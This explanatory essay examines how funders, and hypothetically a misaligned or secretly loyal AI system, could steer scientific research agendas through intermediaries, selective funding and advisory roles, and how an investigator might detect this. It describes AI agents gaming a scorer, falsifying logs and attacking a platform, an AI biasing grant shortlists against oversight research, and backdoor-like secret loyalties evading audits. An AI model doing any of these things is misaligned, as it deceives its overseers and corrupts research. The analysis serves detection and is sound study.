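# Detecting an AI system that steers scientific research agendas through funding intermediaries

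## How funders shape what scientists study

A research agenda is the set of questions a scientific field works on and how much effort each question gets. Governments, charities and companies shape it by deciding which work to pay for, and most of them do so openly. Some companies, including tobacco and sugar companies, have instead funded research through foundations, professional societies and charities that hid the source of the money or made it look more respectable.

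An AI system that controls money, or advises the people who hand it out, could in principle steer research agendas through funding, as companies have. Nobody has documented a case of an AI system doing this deliberately, so most of what anyone can say about it is inferred from the long record on companies. Lawsuits, leaks, tax filings and publication statistics exposed the companies, but we don't know whether any of these would expose an AI.

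### From a call for proposals to a career

Funders often begin by issuing a call for proposals, which announces what they will pay for. In an open call, scientists propose their own ideas and other scientists judge them. In a targeted call, the funder picks the topic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research, uses both.

Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, studied targeted NIH calls that set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject such as paediatric brain tumours. To isolate the effect of a grant, he compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget constraints. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. Myers also used scientists' decisions about which competitions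 to enter, and how far each topic was from their earlier work, to estimate the cost of redirecting research. He found that a 30% change in a scientist's research had an expected cost of about $4 million, which is more than any common NIH grant pays.

Research on other funders has mixed results. *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?* (Madsen and Nielsen, 2024) matched 10,475 British grant holders and found that those funded on themes chosen by the funder shifted their interests more than those who had proposed their own. Both groups tended to return toward their earlier interests after the funding ended. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) found that American scientists moved toward the topic of their grants, most of all under ARPA-E, an energy agency that aims to attract newcomers.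 But *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, a Research on Research Institute (RoRI) study of Norwegian and Swiss grants, found no clear evidence that targeted funding changes what researchers study more than open funding does.

In a Swedish study, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) found that applicants to targeted calls moved toward the topic more than similar scientists who never applied, and that rejected applicants moved about as much as funded ones. Writing a proposal may change what people work on, or the calls may have attracted people who were already heading that way. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have settled which explanation is right. If writing the proposal causes the shift, a funder can steer scientists it never pays, and financial records will not show that influence.

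Paying scientists to change subject looks expensive, and the change often doesn't last. Hill, Yin and colleagues analysed millions of papers and patents and also found that the impact of new work drops steeply the further researchers move from what they did before. It is much easier to fund people who already work on the favoured subject, since they don't need to be persuaded. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) cites an earlier conclusion that this is the most effective way to promote a topic.

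The way funders choose between proposals can influence what scientists study, even when nobody specifies a topic. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) collects evidence that reviewers give novel proposals lower ratings, including in a Swiss programme where scientists with a record of novel work were less likely to win funding. One explanation is that reviewers focus too much on feasibility. If so, whoever writes the scoring criteria can influence what research an open competition funds.

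An early grant can determine who has a laboratory ten years later without making much difference to how much they publish. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a competition in which applicants just above the funding line later received more than twice as much money as those just below it. Winners had more resources for writing further applications, and losers stopped competing. In *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, Stavropoulou and Viney (2026) studied 814 finalists for early-career awards from Britain's Medical Research Council and found that winners there also secured more research income later. Overall, the winners did not publish more papers or receive more citations than the losers, although the women among them were cited more.

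Mitchell and McCambridge (2021), in *The ‘snowball effect’*, interviewed seven researchers who had taken alcohol-industry money early in their careers, mostly from grant-making bodies that the industry paid for. The grants were small and, by every account, came with no conditions, but more industry money followed. Five of the seven were invited to advise industry bodies, typically by sitting on the committees that awarded the next round of grants, and all five accepted. The interviews show how a funder can gain influence over a field without giving instructions, but the sample is tiny and includes no similar researchers who went without industry money.

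### Steering the questions and bending the answers

Results bias is the tendency of sponsored studies to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor. Agenda steering means changing which questions scientists study.

Research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice provides an example of results bias. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes an analysis of 206 publications on the health effects of these drinks. The odds of a favourable conclusion were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the study than when no industry money was involved. None of the 16 intervention studies sponsored only by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19.

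Suppose the manufacturer instead pays for research on exercise and obesity. Exercise does matter to health, and every study may be honestly conducted, well designed and correct, leaving critics no bad paper to challenge. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that when researchers sorted projects sponsored by the food industry, 40% concerned lack of physical activity and 10% concerned highly processed food. Any damage would come from displacing research on sugar that the same scientists would otherwise have done, and this is hard to detect because critics can't examine studies that were never carried out.

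Steering is harder to detect than bias in results. An investigator can check for biased results by comparing sponsored and independent studies of the same question, or by repeating the experiment. But detecting steering requires knowing what the field would have studied without the money. Nobody can observe that, so the investigator has to estimate it from a comparison group or a model, and people can dispute either one.

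*The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles* examined articles published in ten leading nutrition journals in 2018. Findings favoured the food industry in 55.6% of articles with industry involvement and in 9.7% of a random sample without it. Some of that gap may come from slanted analysis, and some may come from sponsors choosing questions that were likely to have favourable answers. The percentages alone can't separate the two effects.

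Checking the quality of each study doesn't help much either. Lisa Bero, who studies bias in science, summarised the evidence for a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Company-sponsored drug studies reported significant benefits more often than other studies did, yet standard assessments of their methods found no significant difference in the risk of bias. If those assessments miss bias in a study's results, they can't detect a funder's influence on which questions get studied.

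### "Safe" research

In *The Science for Profit Model*, Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021) reviewed 68 publications on how companies influence science in eight industries: alcohol, chemicals, mining and other extraction, food and drink, fossil fuels, gambling, pharmaceuticals and tobacco. They coded the texts line by line and sorted what they found into 19 strategies.

Six of the strategies concern the conduct and publication of research. Companies fund "safe" research, and they carry out risky research in secret so that they can hide the results if they are unfavourable. They control the design and analysis of the studies they pay for. They also influence what outside bodies fund and try to block grants for unwelcome work. Finally, they fill the literature with favourable papers and suppress unfavourable ones.

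"Safe" research matters most for agenda steering. It may be methodologically sound, but its focus ensures that no result will harm the sponsor. When evidence linking smoking to cancer began to appear, tobacco companies paid for studies of other possible causes, such as hormones. Finding that hormones cause some cancers would provide a rival explanation to smoking, while finding that they don't would leave the case against cigarettes unchanged. Since neither result would hurt the company, it has no reason to interfere with the study.

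Legg and colleagues found this strategy in all eight industries. Alcohol companies paid for research on alcohol education, which keeps attention on programmes for drinkers and away from regulation of sellers. In the National Academies volume, Bero describes how the gambling industry paid for research on the psychological and genetic traits of addicted gamblers. She calls such work "distracting research".

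Of the six strategies, this one needs the least concealment. It doesn't involve hiding data or threatening authors, so a whistleblower has less to leak. A written plan or a pattern across many grants might reveal it.

Legg and colleagues found all 19 of the Science for Profit Model's strategies in the tobacco industry but only 10 in gambling. They warn that the gaps don't prove innocence, because litigation opened the internal files of some industries and not others. Secret "risky" research turned up in four of the eight industries, and the published literature doesn't show how many of the other four did it too. This uneven evidence limits the model's use for detection.

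### What intermediaries hide and what they lend

A funding intermediary is a body that passes money from a source to researchers. The ultimate funder is the party whose money pays for a grant or whose aims shape it, regardless of who issues it. Companies have used many kinds of intermediary, which benefit them in different ways.

Some funding intermediaries keep donors anonymous. With a donor-advised fund, for example, a donor recommends grants from an account at a charity, and the charity reports those grants in its own name. Law firms have served a similar purpose. The tobacco industry covertly recruited scientists through the law firm Covington and Burling.

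A company that funds a professional society or a university hides little of its involvement and gains prestige. Coca-Cola openly became a corporate partner of the American Dietetic Association. ExxonMobil contributed to a $225 million climate and energy project at Stanford University and then advertised the connection. Legg and colleagues note that companies switch between showing and hiding their involvement, depending on which helps more at the time. They found some form of concealment in every industry they examined except gambling.

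Grant-making bodies put distance between companies and the researchers they fund. The European Research Advisory Board got its money from the Brewers of Europe, a trade association, and the Alcoholic Beverage Medical Research Foundation got most of its money from US companies. Both advertised open calls. Researchers who sat on the scientific committees of such bodies told Mitchell and McCambridge that they had little contact with the companies providing the money, and that they refused on the rare occasions when a body tried to interfere. There is no particular reason to doubt them, but even an honest committee can choose only among the proposals it receives, and the people who set up the body decided what it would invite.

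A company can influence research funding through an intermediary it neither owns nor pays. The sugar industry gained access to an expert panel of a US government dental institute and used it to push priorities for taxpayer-funded research away from cutting sugar. An AI system that advises a grant committee would be in much the same position, able to influence which research gets funded without making a payment that investigators could trace.

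### How strong is the evidence on companies?

In 2018, Alice Fabbri and colleagues published the broadest survey of agenda steering, a scoping review, which maps the existing research on a topic. They searched the databases MEDLINE, Scopus and Embase from their beginnings to September 2017, checked reference lists and wrote to experts. They included studies of how sponsorship affects the choice of research questions, whatever the design, field or language, and excluded work that dealt only with methods, results or conclusions.

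Only 36 articles qualified. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry tends to favour products, processes and activities that can be sold. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) explains that medical companies tend to fund work on drugs and devices, while food companies tend to fund work on single nutrients, which, unlike a whole diet, they can add to a manufactured product and advertise. Another seven articles analysed internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. The last ten reported surveys and interviews with researchers.

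The 19 topic comparisons are cross-sectional, meaning each compares sponsors' portfolios at one time. They show what companies fund, but not that the wider field moved or that the scientists would otherwise have worked on something else, since a company may fund drug research by people who were already doing it. The seven document studies come much closer to proving intent, because executives wrote down what they wanted, but they cover only industries whose files became available. The interviews are the weakest of the three for this purpose. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that researchers may not be aware of outside influences on their own agendas, and that studies disagree about whether commercial ties have skewed academic research.

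It seems safe to conclude that companies fund questions that suit them, and that some have done so as part of a deliberate plan. It is much less certain how far this funding has changed what whole fields study.

### Why an AI might steer research

A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could have practical reasons to influence what scientists study, since research on detecting hidden aims in AI models would threaten it and research on a technology it wanted to use would help it. Without falsifying anything, it could favour sound, useful studies of harmless AI errors over studies of concealment. The studies it favoured would be "safe" research in the sense that Legg and colleagues describe. An AI might also do this on behalf of a hidden human if it had been given a secret loyalty, meaning an undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's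 interests. The motive would then be ordinary self-interest, like a tobacco company's, and the AI would be one more intermediary. Both possibilities are hypothetical.

An AI could also steer research unintentionally, and there is some evidence of this. *Risky Business*, an article from the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), describes an analysis of 41 million papers in which James Evans and colleagues found that AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. That might be partly because established fields have more data for the tools to work on. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) discusses Genesis, a US federal programme of AI infrastructure for science whose priorities do not include climate science. It predicts that as such infrastructure spreads, work outside those priorities will become slower, less visible and harder to fund. In this case, the officials who designed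 the programme chose the priorities, and the software only applies them. An investigator who searched the software for a hidden aim would find nothing, even if the shift in what scientists study looked just like the result of a deliberate campaign.

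## Formal models of selective funding

A funder can change what a whole field does without changing any scientist's mind. Suppose half the scientists in a field use one method, half use another, and all produce the same amount of work. A funder then doubles the output of everyone who uses the first method. Newcomers choose between the methods in proportion to the work they see, so two thirds of them choose the first. If each generation completely replaces the last, the first method's share goes from 1/2 to 2/3, then to 4/5 and 8/9. In general, a share of s becomes 2s/(1 + s), so the odds double every generation.

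Nobody in this example switches method or reports anything false. The arithmetic is the same if the two groups differ in the questions they ask, so the example also models agenda steering. If the funder leaves after three rounds, the share stays at 8/9 because newcomers keep joining the two groups in the existing proportions.

### Industrial selection

Philosophers of science have built richer versions of this example as computer simulations, in which artificial scientists follow fixed rules. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) bases its simulation on a medical disaster. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, was cautious, and his group judged the drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead measured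 whether the irregular beats went away, which took days or weeks rather than years and cost far less.

Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. The manufacturers also arranged for Morganroth to chair their conference on how US regulators should evaluate the drugs. The quicker measure gradually became the default, even among researchers with no industry money. Then a large trial, published in 1989, found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. The drugs had killed an estimated tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

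Morganroth held the same views before he worked with industry, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner therefore argue that corruption was not the main cause. The companies found scientists whose methods already suited them and made those scientists more productive, which Holman and Bruner call industrial selection.

The simulation is designed so that funding has no direct effect on what its scientists believe, so money can't sway them without their noticing. Twenty scientists compare a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, with no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time. In each round, every scientist tests whichever option they currently think is better, normally in 50 to 100 trials. They then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to revise their beliefs based on their own and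 their colleagues' results.

The scientists measure success in different ways, so the drug looks better under some methods than others. The sponsor funds anyone whose method gives the drug a success rate above 48%, and each funded scientist runs extra trials. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and the replacement adopts the method of someone already in the field. The most productive scientists are the most likely to pass on their methods.

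Funding therefore influences colleagues immediately through the extra trials and attracts trainees later through the extra output. Even 20 extra trials per round made the community significantly less likely to settle on the right answer, and 100 made it less likely still. The sponsor's threshold was also low. Scientists qualified for money even if their method showed the drug working 49% of the time, which ranks it below no treatment.

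The sponsor can do this only if scientists' methods differ. *Bending pharmaceutical science* (Beyermann, 2025) argues that drug approval rules therefore limit industry's power by narrowing the range of acceptable methods. Agenda steering is harder to block this way because no field could require all its members to study the same question, whereas a regulator can require every drug trial to count deaths.

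The sponsor in this simulation also knows exactly how each scientist's method will perform, which no real funder does. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, suspected that this assumption was producing the result, so they removed it. Their funder had to learn by trial and error over 400 rounds which of 100 scientists tended to produce favourable findings. It still disrupted the scientific consensus, and when methods varied enough it moved the field to the wrong conclusion. The scientists never changed their methods, so the effect didn't depend on copying by newcomers either. However, the model unrealistically gave the funder enough money to fund as many scientists as it liked.

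That funder is a small reinforcement-learning program, software that repeats whatever earns it a reward. Its designers rewarded it for findings that suited industry, and it learned whom to fund without being programmed with a plan for biasing science. This shows that software can discover selective funding, but not that a real AI would have such a goal.

### Sharing real studies selectively

A propagandist can sometimes mislead policy makers without funding any research. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates scientists who test whether a new treatment is better than an old one, and policy makers who do no research but read some of the results. The new treatment is slightly better. Each round, a propagandist sends the policy makers only the scientists' findings that favour the old one. Every study is real and honestly reported. In many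 runs, the scientists correctly conclude that the new treatment is better, while the policy makers become nearly certain that the old one is.

This works because small studies often give misleading results by chance. Suppose the old treatment succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 55%. With ten patients per study, about 26% of studies of the new treatment will show it succeeding less than half the time, so 20 scientists will give the propagandist about five misleading results per round. With 1,000 patients per study, fewer than one study in a thousand will be misleading.

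Weatherall and colleagues describe the result as a tug of war. On average, the scientists' evidence multiplies a policy maker's belief in the truth by a number above 1, and the propagandist's selection multiplies it by a number below 1. If the product is below 1, a long scientific debate makes the policy makers' beliefs worse. Adding scientists may not help, because a policy maker has time to read the work of only a few, while the propagandist can search the work of all of them.

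In another version, the propagandist pays for experiments and publishes only the favourable ones. Its best strategy is to make the studies as small as possible. With enough money to test 1,000 patients, it could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish the 450 or so in which the better treatment failed, whereas a single study of 1,000 patients would almost certainly support that treatment. Sharing other people's work is cheaper and harder to detect, and often more effective.

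The policy makers in these simulations could just as well be a grant committee. An adviser who chose which genuine studies the committee read could persuade it that a question was settled or unpromising, and the committee would then redirect the money itself. Weatherall and colleagues recommend funding a few large studies rather than many small ones, which give a propagandist more to choose from.

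Selection can also mislead when nobody intends it to. In another simulation, policy makers approached the truth more slowly when a journalist always reported one study from each side than when the journalist reported every study.

### True causes that distract

The propagandist in those simulations relies on studies that happen to be wrong. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) analyses how accurate, "safe" research can serve the same purpose for a sponsor by drawing attention to a different cause of the same harm.

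In their example, someone starts out 60% confident that sugary drinks lead to obesity and 40% confident that inactivity does. Learning that obesity has risen makes both more likely, and confidence that sugar is to blame rises to 77%. If good research then establishes that inactivity does cause obesity, confidence in sugar drops to 63%. It drops because inactivity now accounts for some of the rise, which leaves less to attribute to sugar, even though there is no new evidence about sugar itself. Statisticians call this "explaining away", and a perfectly rational person would do it.

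O'Connor and Freeborn argue that accurate research can still make people's beliefs less accurate, because companies choose which causes to publicise and leave people with too little information about the others. That seems right, but the drop from 77% to 63% is the correct response to what the person has learned. The harm comes from the missing research on sugar, which would have pushed the figure back up. The calculation assumes that the two causes are independent and that there are no others.

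*Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* (Schöppl, 2025) comes closest to modelling agenda steering directly. In its simulations, thirty scientists try to work out whether a hypothesis is true from nine pieces of evidence, three of which reveal nothing about it. In one version, a quarter of the scientists look first for the evidence likely to be least informative, but report honestly and reason as well as everyone else. A community with these scientists disagrees more, and its beliefs are further from the best available answer, than a community without them. Uninformative findings take up time that the scientists could have spent passing on useful ones.

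The gap had not fully closed after 100 rounds, but Schöppl expects it to close eventually because the other scientists go on to find the missing evidence. That recovery depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that there are only nine things to find, so the distracting questions run out, whereas real fields have an endless supply of harmless questions. The second is that successful scientists gain no advantage in winning further support.

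### What selection leaves for an investigator

An investigator looking into the heart drugs in 1985 would have found no fabricated data. The researchers could truthfully have said that nobody had told them what to conclude, and their earlier papers would have supported that claim. As Holman and Bruner point out, protecting whistleblowers and guaranteeing the freedom to publish would not have helped.

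The remaining evidence is the pattern of who received money and who didn't. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) looks for such a pattern by measuring how selectively firms invest in particular researchers. A pattern is weaker evidence than a forged result because it may have an innocent explanation. For example, a company might have preferred the quick heartbeat studies only because they were cheap.

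A funder's decisions to stop paying may reveal more than its awards do. Companies cancelled their contracts with Winkle after he identified potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. Cost alone doesn't explain that timing well. An investigator would therefore want records of cancelled grants and rejected proposals, which are much harder to get than a list of awards.

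Weatherall and colleagues note that comparing scientists' results can sometimes expose a biased source. This would work poorly here because, once most of a field has adopted the favoured method, the scientists who still use the other one look like the outliers.

### Rivals, copying and independent money

None of these researchers fitted their simulations to data from a real field. The models show that selective funding can work, and roughly when, but not how much of it has happened. Weatherall and colleagues claim a little more for theirs because historians have documented tobacco companies using the same tactics. The historical evidence supports the mechanism but doesn't establish the size of the effect.

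The doubling example shows which assumptions matter. The table gives the favoured method's share of the field under different funding arrangements. In each case, every scientist produces one unit of work without help, and the sponsor adds one more unit for each scientist it favours.

| Other funding | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| A rival sponsor adds one unit for users of the other method | 50% | 50% | 50% |
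| An independent funder adds one unit for everyone | 60% | 69% | 77% |
| An independent funder adds eight units for everyone | 53% | 55% | 58% |
| An independent funder adds one unit only for those already producing two | 75% | 90% | 96% |

A rival with equal money and opposite interests cancels the effect of selective funding. O'Connor and Freeborn describe how the sugar industry paid for research on fat and heart disease while egg and dairy groups paid for research on sugar and heart disease. But rivals protect only the questions that at least one of them wants answered. If a field divides equally among three questions and sponsors repeatedly double the output on two of them, the third question's share of the field falls from 1/3 to 1/5 after one doubling, 1/9 after two and 1/17 after three.

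The assumptions that newcomers follow output and that funding doubles it are shakier. Stavropoulou and Viney found that award winners published no more overall than the losers. If funding raised output by only 10%, the favoured share would take 22 rounds rather than three to reach 8/9. Students also have their own reasons for choosing topics, and some may prefer a neglected question because it has more left to discover. But grant holders' tendency to drift back to their old interests offers less protection than it seems to, because people who trained on the favoured topic have no earlier interest to return to.

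Large independent funding helps a great deal if it reaches everyone, although in the table it only slows the drift. If it rewards productivity, it makes the drift worse, because the sponsor's money has already made the scientists it funds more productive. Holman and Bruner found the same in their simulation. A public funder that supported the most productive scientists ended up favouring those whose methods suited industry, while one that ignored industry-funded output when judging applicants made the community significantly more accurate. Many of the real heart-drug researchers held both NIH and industry grants.

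Ignoring sponsored output requires knowing which output a sponsor paid for. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that a public funder could reliably identify it even for ordinary companies, because disclosure is so flawed, and a sponsor hidden behind an intermediary would make this harder still. They tested a funder that doesn't need this information because it chooses scientists at random. With only the random funder, every simulated community in the runs they plotted reached the truth. With both the random funder and industry, communities usually took longer to reach the truth and sometimes didn't reach it, but the field could tolerate more variety in methods before industry led it to the wrong answer.

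Real lottery schemes are usually partial lotteries, which draw only among proposals that reviewers have judged good enough. If those reviewers give credit for a long publication list, the sponsor's favourites are more likely to enter the draw.

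## How an AI could direct research money

The sponsors in those simulations had their own money and decided who received it. An AI system might influence which research gets funded even without its own money or the power to decide who receives it. It could advise a funder, control money itself, help its developer choose whom to fund, or serve someone who had secretly trained it to favour them. The table lists the steps each route requires and the company case it most resembles.

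| Route | Steps it needs | Closest company case |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A foundation's staff use the AI to draft calls, summarise proposals or make shortlists. The AI leans the same way each time. Staff follow most of its advice. | The sugar industry's access to an expert panel at a US dental institute |
| Holder of money | The AI gains control of a large sum and gives it to an intermediary that will fund the work it favours. Nobody connects the gift to the AI. | Alcohol companies' grant-making bodies |
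| Developer's programme | An AI company offers researchers grants or free computing. Its own model helps choose the winners, and staff don't correct for the model's preferences. | ExxonMobil's contribution to climate research at Stanford |
| Secret loyalty | Someone with access to training makes the model favour them. The loyalty survives testing, and funders then use the model. | The tobacco industry's covert recruitment of scientists through a law firm |

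### Advising a funder

Some funders already use AI in their grant systems, so the first step is possible now. A model that drafts a call for proposals can define the subject so that some questions fall outside it. The call's wording might influence even applicants who receive no funding, a possibility that Mancuso and Broström left open. A model that summarises proposals can describe one as well planned and another as hard to evaluate. Reviewers already tend to give novel work lower scores, so a few words of doubt about its feasibility might be enough to get it rejected.

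Shortlisting gives the model the most influence. Suppose a foundation receives 200 equally good proposals, 40 of them on how AI models conceal their aims. The model picks 40 of the 200 for a committee to read, and the committee funds ten. A fair shortlist would contain about eight concealment proposals, and the committee would fund about two of them. If the model replaces half of those eight with proposals on other subjects, even an honest committee will fund only about one concealment proposal.

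One year's awards wouldn't be enough to detect this, because even with a fair shortlist, a committee choosing at random would fund at most one concealment proposal about a third of the time. The shortlist is better evidence, since a fair one would contain four or fewer of these proposals only about 6% of the time. But outsiders rarely see shortlists. A partial lottery wouldn't help if the model selected the entrants.

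Rejected applicants see only their own rejections. The foundation's staff are best placed to notice steering. They could read a sample of the proposals the model left out, or have another company's model rank all the proposals. Both checks take time, and the foundation presumably adopted the AI to save time.

It is much less clear that a model would lean the same way each time. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes tests of eight frontier models working inside organisations and reporting to a human supervisor. The models acted to serve the chief executive's personal interests, even at the organisation's expense. An AI adviser might therefore favour whatever a grant programme's director wanted. That would be a problem for the foundation, but directors want different things, so the effects on a whole field would partly cancel out. They would not cancel out if they came from an aim that the model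 itself brought to every foundation, but nobody has shown that any model has such an aim for research funding.

An online forum commenter has suggested that a chatbot could sabotage science most easily by deliberately using poor judgment when a grant-maker asks it to evaluate a proposal. The commenter reasoned that other scientists can check a published paper, while advice to a grant-maker gets little scrutiny. This is speculation, with no evidence that it has happened, but the comparison between papers and advice seems right.

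### Controlling money

Personal AI agents can now spend their users' money. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI extended them to its $20-a-month plan on 2 December 2026 (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Meta's rival agent, Muse, works on long tasks from its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud and has a free version (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026).

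Payment companies limit this spending. Muse pays through Link, Stripe's digital wallet, which asks the user to approve the total of every purchase. If a business doesn't accept Link, Stripe issues a card that works only for the approved purchase. Visa and OpenAI are planning similar controls, including spending caps and merchant restrictions. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that their system could eventually pay business invoices.

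An AI agent that can use a shop's checkout could probably also donate to a charity, since donation pages work in much the same way. But if the agent's owner has to approve each payment, the AI can only recommend gifts, and the owner is the first person who could notice the steering. The sums are also too small to affect a field. Even if the AI supported only people who already worked on its favoured subject, it would need a company's or a rich person's money.

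A donor-advised fund would be a better way for an AI to direct research money than a credit card. If a wealthy donor let an AI agent recommend the grants, outsiders would not see the donor or the agent. The charity holding the account would know who the donor was but might have no reason to ask whether the donor had chosen the grants personally.

An AI would probably need a company to hold large sums without relying on one person's account. Delaware, where more than two thirds of the 500 largest US companies are registered, is considering whether to let software run one. Its secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that an AI agent could raise money or buy companies. Government Technology reports that she thought an agent probably couldn't start an ordinary limited liability company, because Delaware's rules include too many "human touches".

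The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create a new kind of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), with an AI agent as its manager. An AIC could have any lawful purpose except banking, whether or not it made a profit, so it could apparently give grants.

An AIC would do little to hide an AI's involvement, because its name would have to contain "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation, and a public filing would name its single owner. During a trial period, it would also have to tell any organisation who was behind it before doing business with them. A university that took a grant directly from an AIC would therefore know the source of the money, but scientists supported by a charity that had taken the AIC's money might not. The owner could also be another Delaware company, and the filing might then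 not reveal the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the AIC.

The AI manager would have to keep a signed record of everything it did, which state officials could inspect. However, the bill exempts records that the state obtains during the trial from Delaware's freedom-of-information law, so a journalist tracing a suspicious donation couldn't get them from the state, although other agencies, auditors and grand juries could. The bill would also presume that an AI agent intended any consequence a prudent person would have foreseen. This could reduce the need for internal documents, which investigators of companies have had to find to show intent. But it would probably help little with agenda steering, because paying for sound research is legal and a court might never hear the case.

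Delaware's secretary of state and the head of the company Norm Ai defend the AIC in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), a commentary published by Fortune. They argue that legal identity would make an agent's conduct traceable and give the law someone to hold responsible. That is plausible for people who want to follow the rules, but anyone trying to hide an AI's role would avoid the new form and use an ordinary company fronted by a human.

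Delaware's proposal may not become law, and nobody had introduced it in the legislature as of 19 November 2026 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). The chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee has asked Delaware's governor for documents about it (TechSpot, 2026, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*). In Kentucky, by contrast, a planned bill would ensure that AI isn't considered a person and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

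An AI doesn't need legal personhood if it can direct people who have it. Quinn describes a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna sets prices, manages stock and hires employees. Luna's creators set this up openly as an experiment. An agent with money could presumably also pay someone to open an account or run a small foundation. That person could later talk to a reporter, which is how some company schemes came to light.

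### Agents that coordinate

Steering a field this way would take years and probably more than one agent. The best evidence that AI agents can pursue a shared aim nobody gave them comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, and one of them set up a message board there. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that they were mainly trying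 to learn how the automated scorer worked.

One agent assigned tasks to hundreds of others, and some of those passed tasks on. Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. They also tried to falsify the logs of their own actions, wrongly believing that the scorer would check the logs. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale.

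This makes it harder to argue that separate agents could never run a hidden scheme together. It also weakens the value of the signed records in Delaware's bill, since the AI under investigation would write them. But the agents were all pursuing the same immediate reward, a passing score, and showed no sign of seeking money. The message board was active for less than a week in the period METR studied. The agents also left a great deal of evidence, although METR could examine it only because OpenAI handed over more than a thousand transcripts. Even then, METR's staff had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

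### Choosing for the developer

AI companies give outside researchers grants, as well as credits for using their models. If a company's own model helps screen the applicants, it may be advising on research about itself. Everything this route requires is possible in late 2026, except perhaps a consistent preference in the model, which matters most.

Credits can matter as much as cash. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it accepted free credits and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. Many university groups couldn't afford that, so whoever distributes credits influences which experiments on large models are possible. Researchers who hope for more credits might also avoid awkward subjects without anyone asking them to.

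Such a programme might fund plenty of work on harmless errors and very little on concealment because the company wants to avoid bad publicity, because the model favours proposals on harmless errors, or because the concealment proposals were weak. The list of winners would look the same in each case. The company's staff could investigate by comparing the model's scores with their own, but they might not be motivated to do so.

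A model can also favour its developer's views without anyone planning it. In July 2025, users found that xAI's model Grok 4 was consulting Elon Musk's stated opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that xAI, which Musk founded, said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. A model with the same habit could score proposals by what its developer's chief executive would think of them.

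Outsiders know who is paying, so a critic can start from the sponsor's obvious interests and look for a pattern in the grants, as with ExxonMobil at Stanford. The critic would be less likely to learn that a model had helped choose the grants.

### Serving a hidden person

In the fourth route, the AI serves a human motive instead of its own. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) uses "principal" for the actor that a secretly loyal model serves. The principal could be a government, a company or an executive at the firm that built the model. The loyalty counts only if someone planted it deliberately, so Grok's habit would not qualify if xAI's explanation is correct.

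Secret loyalties vary in how easily they activate, from needing a single password to constantly searching for chances to help the principal. They also vary in how much freedom the model has to act, from one fixed response to whatever it judges most useful. Steering grants could require only a narrow trigger and little freedom to act. For example, a drug company might want a model that marks down any proposal to study a particular side effect. A broader loyalty would be more dangerous because the model could recognise threats that the company hadn't thought of, such as a new laboratory method that would reveal the side effect by accident.

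Researchers have built only the narrow kind of secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors who could only question the models mostly failed to detect this loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by Kwon and colleagues, treats it as an open question whether current methods could produce the broader kind.

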